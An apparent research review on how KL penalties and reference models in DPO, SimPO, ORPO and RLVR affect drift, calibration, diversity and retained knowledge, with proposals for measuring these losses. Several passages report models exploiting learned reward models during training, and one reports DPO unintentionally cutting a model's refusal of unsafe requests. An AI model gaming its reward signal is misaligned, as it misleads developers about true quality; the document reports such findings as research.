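Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures guessing with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. A correct answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The score is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the general index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, and avoiding wrong answers counts for 5%.

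The score alone does not show how often a model guesses. On the test's scale from −100 to 100, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 24% wrong scores 36, and so does a model that gets 36% right and declines the rest.

Scores from before and after October 2026 are not comparable either, because the company removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed.

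Outsiders cannot attribute differences between models on this test to anchoring unless the developers publish their training settings. They would need each model's reference, KL coefficient and rewards, and preferably two runs that differ only in the coefficient. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits the model's higher index score partly to fewer hallucinations, but does not trace the reduction to any part of its training. Rewards for abstaining would be one plausible cause, given how much they changed Shi and colleagues' models at a fixed β.

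## What is lost when the reference model is dropped or barely used?

On tests of knowledge and truthfulness, models trained on preferences without a reference model do about as well as models trained with DPO. They seem to stay near their starting point mainly because developers train them briefly and with small steps, and larger steps can cause severe forgetting. DPO's reference term holds the model less closely to the reference than its derivation suggests. In RLVR, many developers have dropped the KL penalty to speed up learning. The limits they keep restrict each update but not the total distance from the original model.

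### Three losses for one preference pair

DPO, SimPO and ORPO all train on a prompt with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), let |y| be the number of tokens in y, and let p(y) = π(y)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The losses for one pair are

DPO: −ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

SimPO: −ln σ( (β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l) − γ )

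ORPO: −ln p(y_w) − λ ln σ( ln[p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))] − ln[p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))] )

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the KL-penalised objective. It rearranges the objective's closed-form solution to express the reward as β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model because both answers have the same prompt.

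*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and adds a fixed margin γ. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts from the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer and adds a term that compares the odds of the two answers, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage.

SimPO's β multiplies a per-token average log-probability and is not a KL coefficient, so its usual values of 2 to 2.5 are not comparable with DPO's 0.01 to 0.1.

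### What the reference does to the gradient

For both DPO and SimPO, a training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. The size of the step depends on a weight between 0 and 1:

DPO: σ( β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] )

SimPO: σ( (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l) − (β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w) + γ )

Suppose both answers have 20 tokens, and the starting model gives one a log-probability of −20 and the other −30. The table compares the case where judges prefer the less likely answer with the case where they prefer the more likely one. DPO uses β = 0.1, and SimPO uses β = 2 and γ = 1. The last two columns show how far the gap between the log-probabilities has to move before the weight falls to 0.1.

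| Judges prefer | Starting weight, DPO | SimPO | Movement needed, DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the less likely answer | 0.50 | 0.88 | 22 nats | 42 nats |
| the likelier answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 22 nats | 22 nats |

DPO treats the two cases alike because it measures only how far the model has moved from the reference. Meng and colleagues describe DPO's reference term as a margin that differs from pair to pair, equal to β times the reference's own gap between the two answers. In these two cases, the margin is −1 when judges prefer the less likely answer and +1 when they prefer the likelier one. SimPO has no reference, so it uses the same margin for every pair and pushes until the preferred answer is ahead by that amount, wherever the model began.

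As a result, DPO leaves much of the reference's ranking in place. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) measured how often a Mistral 7B model gave the better of two held-out answers the higher probability. It did so 43.5% of the time before DPO, 49.5% after DPO with a β of 0.1, and 70.4% with a β of 0.005. Meng and colleagues likewise found that a DPO model ranked only about half of its own training pairs correctly. They count this as a defect, but a penalty meant to preserve the reference model should have this effect.

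Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of DPO without the per-example weight could cause the model to degenerate. SimPO keeps a weight but computes it from the current model alone.

### Both answers can lose probability together

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If training lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount, the loss does not change.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers 40% each and all other answers 20% combined. One trained model gives the preferred answer 79.2%, the rejected answer 0.8% and the others 20%. A second gives the preferred answer 1%, the rejected answer 0.01% and the others nearly 99%. The DPO loss is identical for both models because each makes the preferred answer 100 times as likely as the rejected one. An explicit KL penalty would penalize the second model more, since its reverse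 KL is 1.55 nats and the first model's is 0.51. The derivation of DPO is still correct, but it concerns the optimum over all possible answers, and a finite set of pairs does not determine what happens to answers outside it.

DPO can lower the probability of the answer it trains a model to prefer. *Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), reports DPO runs on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Most of that loss was harmless, because the probability went to variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. Similar answers share much of their internal representation, so training that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely.

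The effect can make training do the opposite of what was intended. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations prevented this better than adding a supervised term to the loss. The same thing could presumably happen to abstention if both answers in a pair were ways of saying "I don't know", but Razin and colleagues didn't test admissions of ignorance.

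The loss of probability extends beyond the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers falls sharply on test data. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues write in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) that developers usually run DPO for only a few epochs because of this shift of probability towards unseen answers.

### How small can β be?

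Even so, the reference term has an effect, and Liu and colleagues found the point at which it becomes too weak. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The table gives the win rate in per cent, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
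| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier recipes for these models. Halving it further made performance worse. At small values, the probabilities of a small share of tokens changed by very large amounts, which Liu and colleagues suspect causes the instability.

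They also tried DPO without a reference model or any substitute for one, and it did not beat DPO with a reference model and the best β. DPO with a tuned β also outperformed ORPO, reversing the ranking reported in the ORPO paper.

### What would a reference-free model preserve at the optimum?

Çağatan and Akgün, in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), show that SimPO, apart from its length normalisation and margin, corresponds to maximising

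E[ r(y) ] + α · H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. The optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)/α), and the reference model has disappeared from it. This is the KL-penalised solution with a reference that makes every string equally likely.

With an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives equal probabilities to answers with equal rewards. If an SFT model splits 70–30 between two answers that earn the same reward, the KL-penalised optimum keeps that split, while the entropy optimum changes it to 50–50 and loses any information about the facts that the original probabilities contained.

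The model would also lose fluency. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, so a single good answer would have to score 108α above all the others to get even half the probability.

Real SimPO models write fluent text, so they must be far from this optimum. They retain any properties of the base model because they began as SFT models and training stopped early.

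### Substitutes for the anchor

In place of a reference model, ORPO uses a supervised term that directly keeps the probability of the preferred answers high. This pulls the model towards the preference dataset rather than the base model. Because the term is a log loss, it should still favour calibrated probabilities on text like the preferred answers. But it does not separate good answers from bad ones. When Hong and colleagues trained a small model on preferred answers alone, the probability of the rejected answers rose almost as much as that of the preferred ones, which is why ORPO needs its second term.

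SimPO's length normalisation prevents long, repetitive text. When Meng and colleagues removed it, the model produced such text, and Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Raising the margin γ lowered the probability of the preferred answers, which improved the model at first but could eventually make it degenerate.

Neither device limits drift in general. Meng and colleagues measured "reasonably small" drift in their models, which they credit to a low learning rate, a varied preference dataset and the natural robustness of language models. They trained for a single pass, with learning rates between 3e-7 and 1e-6. Raising β reduced the drift in both methods, though more steeply in DPO. They measured drift on preferred answers from a held-out set, not on text the model had written, so the result may not reflect changes in what users would see.

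The learning rate turned out to matter a great deal. After Meng and colleagues released a SimPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, users complained that it had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues then repeated the training at lower rates:

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
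| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling Llama's learning rate from 5e-7 to 1e-6 lowered its accuracy by about 20 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU, while its chat score went up. Gemma 2 9B lost almost nothing on either test across a similar range of rates, so a rate that is safe for one model may harm another. The Llama comparison has no DPO runs at the same rates, so we can't tell from it whether a reference term would have prevented the damage.

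The model may have kept some of the knowledge it seemed to lose. These MMLU scores come from prompts without worked examples. With five worked examples in the prompt, what appears to be the same released model scored 66.5%, compared with 67.1% before SimPO. The two test suites also differ in other ways, but the large gap between their results suggests that training changed how the model answers more than what it knows.

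### Knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics

Meng and colleagues compared nine training methods from four starting points, two based on Mistral 7B and two on Llama 3 8B. They tuned each method separately. The table averages their results over the four starting points. CPO uses DPO's loss without the reference model and adds a supervised term.

| Method | Reference | Supervised term | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
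|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 63.1 | 51.0 | 45.9 |
| DPO | yes | no | 62.6 | 58.1 | 37.6 |
| SimPO | no | no | 62.3 | 59.8 | 34.9 |
| CPO | no | yes | 62.9 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| ORPO | no | yes | 63.6 | 56.2 | 48.4 |

The reference model made almost no difference to MMLU scores. TruthfulQA scores rose with every method, and rose most with SimPO. Meng and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained examples that stressed truthfulness. If so, the gains would have come more from the data than from the loss function.

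The methods differ in mathematics, where the supervised term seems to matter more than the reference model. DPO lost eight points on average despite its reference model, while CPO and ORPO, which have a supervised term but no reference model, lost nothing. One exception is RRHF, which also has a supervised term. Its score fell from 28% to 5% when training began from one of the Mistral starting points, though it stayed within about three points of the starting score for the other three.

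Adding a supervised term to SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Developers who choose a method by its chat score will therefore tend to leave out the supervised term, even though it protects math performance.

### Do the methods differ after tuning?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues argue in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026) that much of the apparent advantage of one method over another comes from unequal tuning. They trained models with eight methods in the same two stages, SFT and then preference training, and gave ORPO a β like DPO's. For the main comparisons, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method.

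A GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries 91.2% of the time, SimPO's 91.6% and ORPO's 90.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, whether a method compares two answers or scores each one separately mattered more than whether its loss contained a reference model, which had no consistent effect. The four methods that compare answers, including DPO, SimPO and ORPO, won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions, while the other four won 13.5% to 17.3%.

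Removing ORPO's supervised term raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in this comparison from 13.4% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. All three runs started from the same SFT model.

Two results hint that the reference model still has some effect. When the SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO, which both have a reference model, generally did better than the other methods. Raising β in DPO also brings the drift close to zero, while ORPO has no such setting because its preference term doesn't include the SFT model.

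These comparisons measure chat quality and drift. Two models with the same win rate can have very different calibration, and can also differ in how much their answers vary between samples, because judges see one answer at a time and never the probabilities behind it. The closed forms suggest that DPO should retain more of the SFT model's relative probabilities on pairs that judges rate as nearly equal, while SimPO should override them.

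### Without a reference, drift has nothing to pull it back

SimPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which limits how far it can go wrong. Çağatan and Akgün tested training a model on its own new answers instead. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. Some runs had the usual KL penalty and others had an entropy bonus averaged over the length of the answer.

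At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with the KL penalty, every run that used an entropy term instead began to exploit the reward model. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved on its SFT version, but it did equally well with the entropy coefficient set to zero, so the improvement came from the lower learning rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT version even at half that rate.

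Suppose a drifting model starts to write a 20-token string to which it gives a log-probability of −20 and the reference model gives −60. The KL penalty subtracts 40β from that answer's reward, and the penalty grows as the gap between the two log-probabilities widens. The entropy term instead rewards the drift by adding 20β, because it gives a bonus to any string the model considers somewhat unlikely.

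Limiting the size of each update did not help. PPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by about 20% since the answers were sampled. Çağatan and Akgün narrowed this range to 0.01% on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it still drifted until it exploited the reward. They ran each setting only once, on older and fairly small models, but the failures were large.

### Why RLVR recipes leave out the penalty

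RLVR also trains on the model's own answers, but many developers now set β to zero. The main justification, given in the RLHF Book lecture on regularisation, is that an automatic check is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. If the reward is right, a penalty meant to guard against its errors is less needed.

The other reason for dropping the penalty is speed. The GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Dropping the reference model also saves some computation, because it would otherwise have to score every answer. In preference training, SimPO, which has no reference model, took about 20% less time to run than a standard DPO implementation. The saving is probably a smaller share of the running time in RLVR, where generating long answers takes up much of it.

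TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, sets β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. In its tests, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Removing the penalty is sensible if the aim is to complete more tasks, but the results are also evidence that even a small penalty kept some of the model's behavior from changing.

None of these reasons concerns calibration or variety. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the original proportions among equally rewarded answers.

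### What still limits drift

Training a model on its own answers keeps it closer to its starting point than SFT on answers from another source would. The OLMo 2 run with β set to zero gives some idea of how far a model drifts without the KL penalty. Over about a million sampled answers, the reward climbed, while the KL from the reference rose at first and then fluctuated without a steady increase. The lecture presents this as a healthy curve. The run started from the base model, so the logged KL measures drift from the base model itself, though only on training prompts.

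Most recipes also restrict each update, but they measure the change from the model that generated the current batch of answers rather than from the reference model. The generating model is replaced as training goes on. If the limit lets a token's probability rise by 20% per round, a token that starts at 1% can reach 95% in 25 rounds without breaking the limit.

Current work on regularisation is mostly about this second kind of distance. Agents may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and by then the copy that generated the early turns may be out of date. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can also compute slightly different probabilities. In TMax, instabilities were absent below five turns and increased beyond ten. GLM-5, Kimi and a method called DPPO all ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating and training models. This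 keeps training stable, but the trained model can still end up far from the base model.

### Replacing the reference during training

A developer can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. Some iterative forms of preference training do this every round, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which updating the reference improved DPO. Updating the reference lets the model keep changing while the penalty keeps it close to a recent version of itself.

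The closed form shows what this does to the link with the original model. If each stage reaches its optimum and the rewards stay the same, the result after n stages is

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β )

where π_0 is the first reference. Ten stages at a β of 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one stage at 0.01.

At a β of 0.1, the model that was 70% confident in an answer with a reward advantage of 0.2 becomes 94.5%, 99.2% and 99.9% confident after successive stages. The drift measured in each stage is 0.19, 0.033 and 0.005 nats, so the model appears from the training log to be stabilizing. After the third stage, it is 0.35 nats from the original, which is more than the 0.23 nats the three figures add up to, because KL divergences do not add like distances.

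If every stage of training reached its exact optimum, answers with equal rewards would keep their original proportions through any number of stages. Real training distorts those proportions, and resetting the reference model to the current model makes the distortion permanent. If a model used two correct methods in a 90–10 ratio and training has shifted this to 99–1, the penalty pulls weakly back towards 90–10 before the reset and towards 99–1 after it.

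The reference can be a separate model rather than an earlier version of the one being trained. Liu and colleagues ran DPO with stronger models as the reference, and this helped when the two models were similar enough. The KL coefficient then controls the trained model's distance from that other model, so a small distance no longer indicates how much the trained model has kept from its own pretraining.

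## How should these losses be measured?

To show that the KL penalty protects a property, an experiment has to compare a penalised run with an unpenalised run stopped early at the same reward or the same drift from the base model. Without that control, the benefit may come only from the model having moved less. Researchers also have to check what their software penalises, because some common implementations apply a different penalty from the intended one, or none at all. The usual measure of each property can mislead, so researchers need a second measure of each.

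### The runs to compare

All runs should start from the same SFT model and use the same prompts, reward, learning rate and limits on step size, so that only β differs. Values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would cover most current practice and include one value well above it. Three random seeds for each value would make 15 runs, and each should save checkpoints throughout.

Testing the base and SFT models as well shows how much of the loss came from each stage. Suppose the ECE is 0.04 in the base model, 0.10 after SFT, 0.20 after reinforcement learning with β at zero, and 0.14 with β at 0.1. SFT added 0.06, which the penalty could not have prevented because the SFT model was the reference. Reinforcement learning added another 0.10 without the penalty and only 0.04 with it. This smaller increase is still not evidence for the penalty itself, since the run with β at 0.1 probably also drifted less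 from the SFT model.

Tu and colleagues recommend using at least three seeds and reporting the spread, and warn that seeds and decoding settings alone can move AIME scores by three to five points. Evaluating one trained model three times, as Thede and colleagues did, measures the noise in the test but not the variation between training runs. The scores being compared must also use the same sampling budget. One 1.5-billion-parameter model had a published score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, but scored 30.9% when Tu and colleagues averaged 32 single attempts under standard settings.

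The test questions should also be new to the model, because its confidence in an answer it has memorised is weak evidence of its calibration elsewhere. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math 7B only the first 80% of each problem in an older mathematics set, it answered 58% of them correctly, but it answered none correctly on the 2025 AIME.

### Why early stopping is the essential control

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model so that they could measure true quality cheaply. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against the proxies. As the language models drifted from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. Changing β did not change the gold score at a given drift. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier,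 which stopping the run would also have done. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

If calibration behaves like the gold score, a sweep in which calibration improves with β gives no more information about the penalty than a sweep of stopping times would. But Gao and colleagues did not measure calibration, and their penalised models differed from the early-stopped ones, with higher proxy scores at equal drift. A reader commenting on leogao's forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* asked how far a penalised model is from an early-stopped one at the same drift, but the researchers did not have the data.

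In theory, stopping training sooner and using a larger β should have similar effects. As described earlier, n stages that each reach the optimum and then reset the reference end at the same model as one stage with β divided by n. If the stages are very small, this describes training that limits each update but has no fixed reference. Stopping that training sooner gives exactly the model that a larger β would have given, so no measurement could distinguish the two.

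Real training departs from this ideal. In the earlier mathematics problem, the base model used one correct method in 9% of samples and another in 1%. With a β of about 0.23, the ideal model is 90% accurate, keeps the 9-to-1 ratio and has drifted 1.76 nats. Plain gradient ascent without a penalty, stopped at 90% accuracy, gives a ratio of about 73 to 1 and a drift of 1.81 nats. At equal accuracy and nearly equal drift, the ideal model uses the rarer method in 9% of its answers and the unpenalized model uses it in 1.2%. A difference like this would be good evidence for the anchor.

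Comparing runs with and without the penalty at equal reward shows whether the penalty achieves that reward with smaller losses, while comparing them at equal drift shows whether it does anything beyond keeping the model close to the base model. If the penalised model is better calibrated at equal reward but not at equal drift, closeness to the base model protects calibration, and a lower learning rate or a shorter run might work as well. "Reward" here should mean true quality on held-out prompts, since the penalty can raise the proxy score without improving the answers.

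Saved checkpoints rarely match exactly, but the curves are smooth enough to interpolate. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score in reinforcement learning as d · (a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the drift and a and b are constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods.

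Comparing models at equal drift works only within one algorithm. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the original model, or 1.84 nats for 16 answers. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Some changes add drift without affecting the reward, and a targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little drift.

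### Which drift to report

The reverse KL can stay small even when training almost eliminates an answer. In the earlier example, where training cut a method from 10% of answers to one in a million, the reverse KL is 0.105 nats and would barely rise if the method became even rarer. The forward KL is 1.06 nats and rises by another 0.23 with each further tenfold fall. Reporting both takes little extra work, since estimating the forward KL requires only samples from the reference model.

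Longer answers raise the drift per answer even when the average per token stays the same, so both figures are worth reporting. Neither is very informative about calibration, because most of the drift may be in style. For short questions, it is better to group the samples by meaning and compute the divergence between the two models' distributions over final answers.

Training logs cover only the training prompts, so the experiment should also measure drift on held-out prompts of the same kind and on prompts about unrelated subjects, and report it separately for each subject.

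Sampled estimates of drift are noisy. In the example of the Australian capital, where training moved a 60–40 split to 90–10, single-sample estimates have a standard deviation of 0.54 nats, more than twice the true value of 0.23. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents an estimator that removes much of this noise without extra computation. Both models already compute probabilities for every possible next token, so one can calculate the exact divergence at each position instead of using only the sampled token. In the example, every sample then gives 0.23. Amini and colleagues prove that their estimator's variance is never higher than the simple estimator's, and in their tests on GPT-2 its estimates varied the least of all the methods compared.

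The estimate in many training logs is a different one, known as K3:

K3 = ln(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1

K3 is never negative and has the right average, but Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. This matters most when a model has dropped an answer. If the trained model says "Canberra" practically every time, the true drift is 0.51 nats, but each "Canberra" gives a K3 of only 0.11. The missing 0.40 comes from "Sydney" samples that almost never occur. Logged K3 values can therefore be low just when the model has lost most of its variety.

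### Does the code apply the intended penalty?

The choice of estimator has a larger effect when software uses it to train the model. Software can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The two methods are not equivalent, because KL is an average over answers the model itself produces. Changing the parameters changes each answer's log-ratio, ln(π/π_ref), and also how often the model gives that answer. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect. For the K1 estimator, which is the log-ratio itself, that effect averages to zero because raising the probabilities of some answers must lower those of others.

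In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derived the gradient for each combination and trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics with β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | What training minimises, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
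| K3 in the loss | A forward KL at each token | Stable |

A sweep of β with K1 in the loss would compare runs that have the same objective but different amounts of noise, so finding no benefit would not show whether the anchor helps. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that this combination failed in diffusion language models: the estimated KL fell below zero and training became unstable.

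The formula for K3 in the reward may explain why those runs collapsed. When the model moves from a 60–40 split between two answers to a 90–10 split, the reverse KL is 0.23 nats and the forward KL is 0.31. The reverse KL minus the forward KL is negative, so the penalty rewards the model for drifting. If the model gives an answer zero probability, the forward KL becomes infinite, so this reward has no upper limit.

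GRPO's standard KL penalty is the K3 estimator, applied in the loss. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) call its restraining effect "completely incidental", because it comes entirely from the π_ref/π − 1 term, which is included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by a constant leaves the average KL estimate unchanged but scales the restraint by that constant. GRPO runs described as using a reverse KL penalty may therefore have used something closer to a forward one. The optimum under a forward penalty leaves much more probability on lower-scoring answers, as the earlier 70–30 example showed.

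Shah and colleagues got better accuracy with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. At a β of 0.05, K1's relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama it was 16% and 4%. Raising β lowered accuracy with both methods. But in the Qwen checkpoints they examined further, K3 in the loss left the model with higher entropy and a lower forward KL from the reference, so the less accurate method may have preserved more variety. Shah and colleagues did not test calibration.

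Applying their advice to GRPO also takes care, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalties, and the division cancels β. A coefficient of 0.001 then has the same effect as one of 0.1. Shah and colleagues avoided this by using RLOO, which does not divide. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the penalty after the division. It penalizes each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, because an early token affects the ones that follow. In the paper's main test with a large model, this gave higher pass@16, higher entropy and less drift than a penalty in the loss.

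K2, which is half the squared log-ratio, has the opposite fault to K1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating K2 gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for a single token, though its value is wrong. In the Australian example, it averages 0.17 instead of 0.23. K2 is therefore suitable as a loss term but not for reporting the KL. Tang and Munos point out that any penalty computed token by token in the loss still ignores how each token affects later ones.

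One low-compute way to test an implementation is to start from a model that has already drifted, switch off the reward and train on the penalty alone. The drift should fall towards zero. When Tang and Munos tried this in a small simulation, using K1 in the loss made the drift grow.

The run with β at zero can also fail for an unrelated reason. Large training systems often train a model on answers that an older copy of it generated. When Shah and colleagues tested this setup, runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with a β of 0.005 stayed stable if the penalty was K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Any penalty looks protective when compared with a collapsed run, so the unpenalised control needs fresh samples or another way to stay stable.

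### Calibration: a lower ECE can mean less information

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. It gives 95% confidence on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones, so its ECE is 0.075. Training then changes its confidence to 70% on every question but doesn't change its answers. It is still right 70% of the time overall, so its ECE falls to zero, but its confidence no longer helps a user decide which answers to check.

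The Brier score, which averages the squared error in confidence, detects the loss, rising from 0.176 to 0.210 (lower is better). *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) explains that the score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, which is lower when the confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Here the calibration part falls from 0.006 to zero, while the refinement part rises from 0.170 to 0.210.

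If a model's accuracy rises enough, its Brier score can improve even as its calibration gets worse. For example, a model that goes from 70% right at 70% confidence to 90% right at 100% confidence improves its score from 0.21 to 0.10, even though it has become overconfident. Evaluations should therefore report the score's calibration and refinement terms separately, alongside accuracy.

The ECE has further problems because it groups answers by confidence. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) warns that the result varies significantly with the choice of groups. Small groups inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence and each group holds 20 questions, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.08. Wide groups can hide errors, a weakness that *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) also notes. If answers given 82% confidence are right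 90% of the time, and an equal number given 88% confidence are right 80% of the time, a group covering both shows no error.

The smooth calibration error, defined earlier, needs no groups. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) finds that binned measures need more data for the same accuracy and track the true distance from calibration less closely. Błasiok and colleagues define that distance as the smallest average change to the model's probabilities that would make them perfectly calibrated. The smooth error gives only a range for this distance. By the bounds quoted in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025), a smooth error of 0.005 is compatible with a distance anywhere from 0.005 to 0.4. According to *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025), a small smooth error implies a small ECE when accuracy changes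 continuously with confidence. If the two errors differ sharply, the cause may be a jump in accuracy like the one in the earlier counterexample.

Temperature scaling then shows how much of the calibration loss came from a general sharpening of the model's probabilities. For each model, researchers fit one temperature on half the questions and measure calibration on the other half. If the penalised model's advantage over the early-stopped one disappears after scaling, the KL penalty prevented only damage that adjusting the temperature can repair. An advantage that remains is stronger evidence for the penalty. The test should include a subject not used to fit the temperature, since the right value can differ between subjects.

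### Diversity: count distinct answers that are good enough

Random text is extremely varied, so a measure of variety has to account for quality. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input and returned a result, and two programs were distinct if their results differed on at least one input. Each model's score was the share of its programs that were valid and distinct from the others.

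The models' ranking depended on the measure. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 2.5 standard deviations above SFT models on distinct valid programs because many more of their programs worked. Yet their code looked more alike on measures of wording and syntax, and among valid programs alone they produced more repeats, by 3.1 standard deviations. The first result matters to a user who wants many usable programs, while a researcher asking whether training preserved variety needs the comparison among valid programs alone.

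Shypula and colleagues point out that, when only valid answers are counted, the share that are distinct tends to fall as a model produces more of them. Suppose two models each choose evenly among ten kinds of valid program, but one produces 10 valid programs and the other 30. On average, 65% of the first model's programs are distinct, compared with 32% of the second's. The chance that two randomly chosen valid programs differ is 90% for both models, so it is a fairer measure. This works only if both programs in each pair are valid. The paper's pairwise formula also counts a valid and a broken program as different, so a model that writes the same working program half the time and fails the rest would score about 0.5.

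For RLVR, pass@k plays a similar role, but it counts lucky guesses as successes. On a four-option question, random guessing succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. It helps to require valid reasoning as well as the right answer, and to count the distinct correct methods. Evaluators should also test each model at several sampling temperatures, because a user might be able to remove a difference between two runs by changing the temperature.

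### Knowledge: ask for the same fact in several ways

*CapTrack* distinguishes what a model can do when prompted well from what it does by default. This distinction also helps to tell facts that were erased from facts the model still knows but doesn't express. Researchers can test each fact with a plain question, with a prompt that includes several worked examples, and with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones.

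If the trained model fails the plain question but answers correctly when given examples, it still has the fact. If it fails both and the probe succeeds, some trace of the fact remains, though perhaps not in a form the model can use. If all three tests fail but succeeded on the SFT model, the trained model has probably lost the fact, though a better prompt or probe might still find it.

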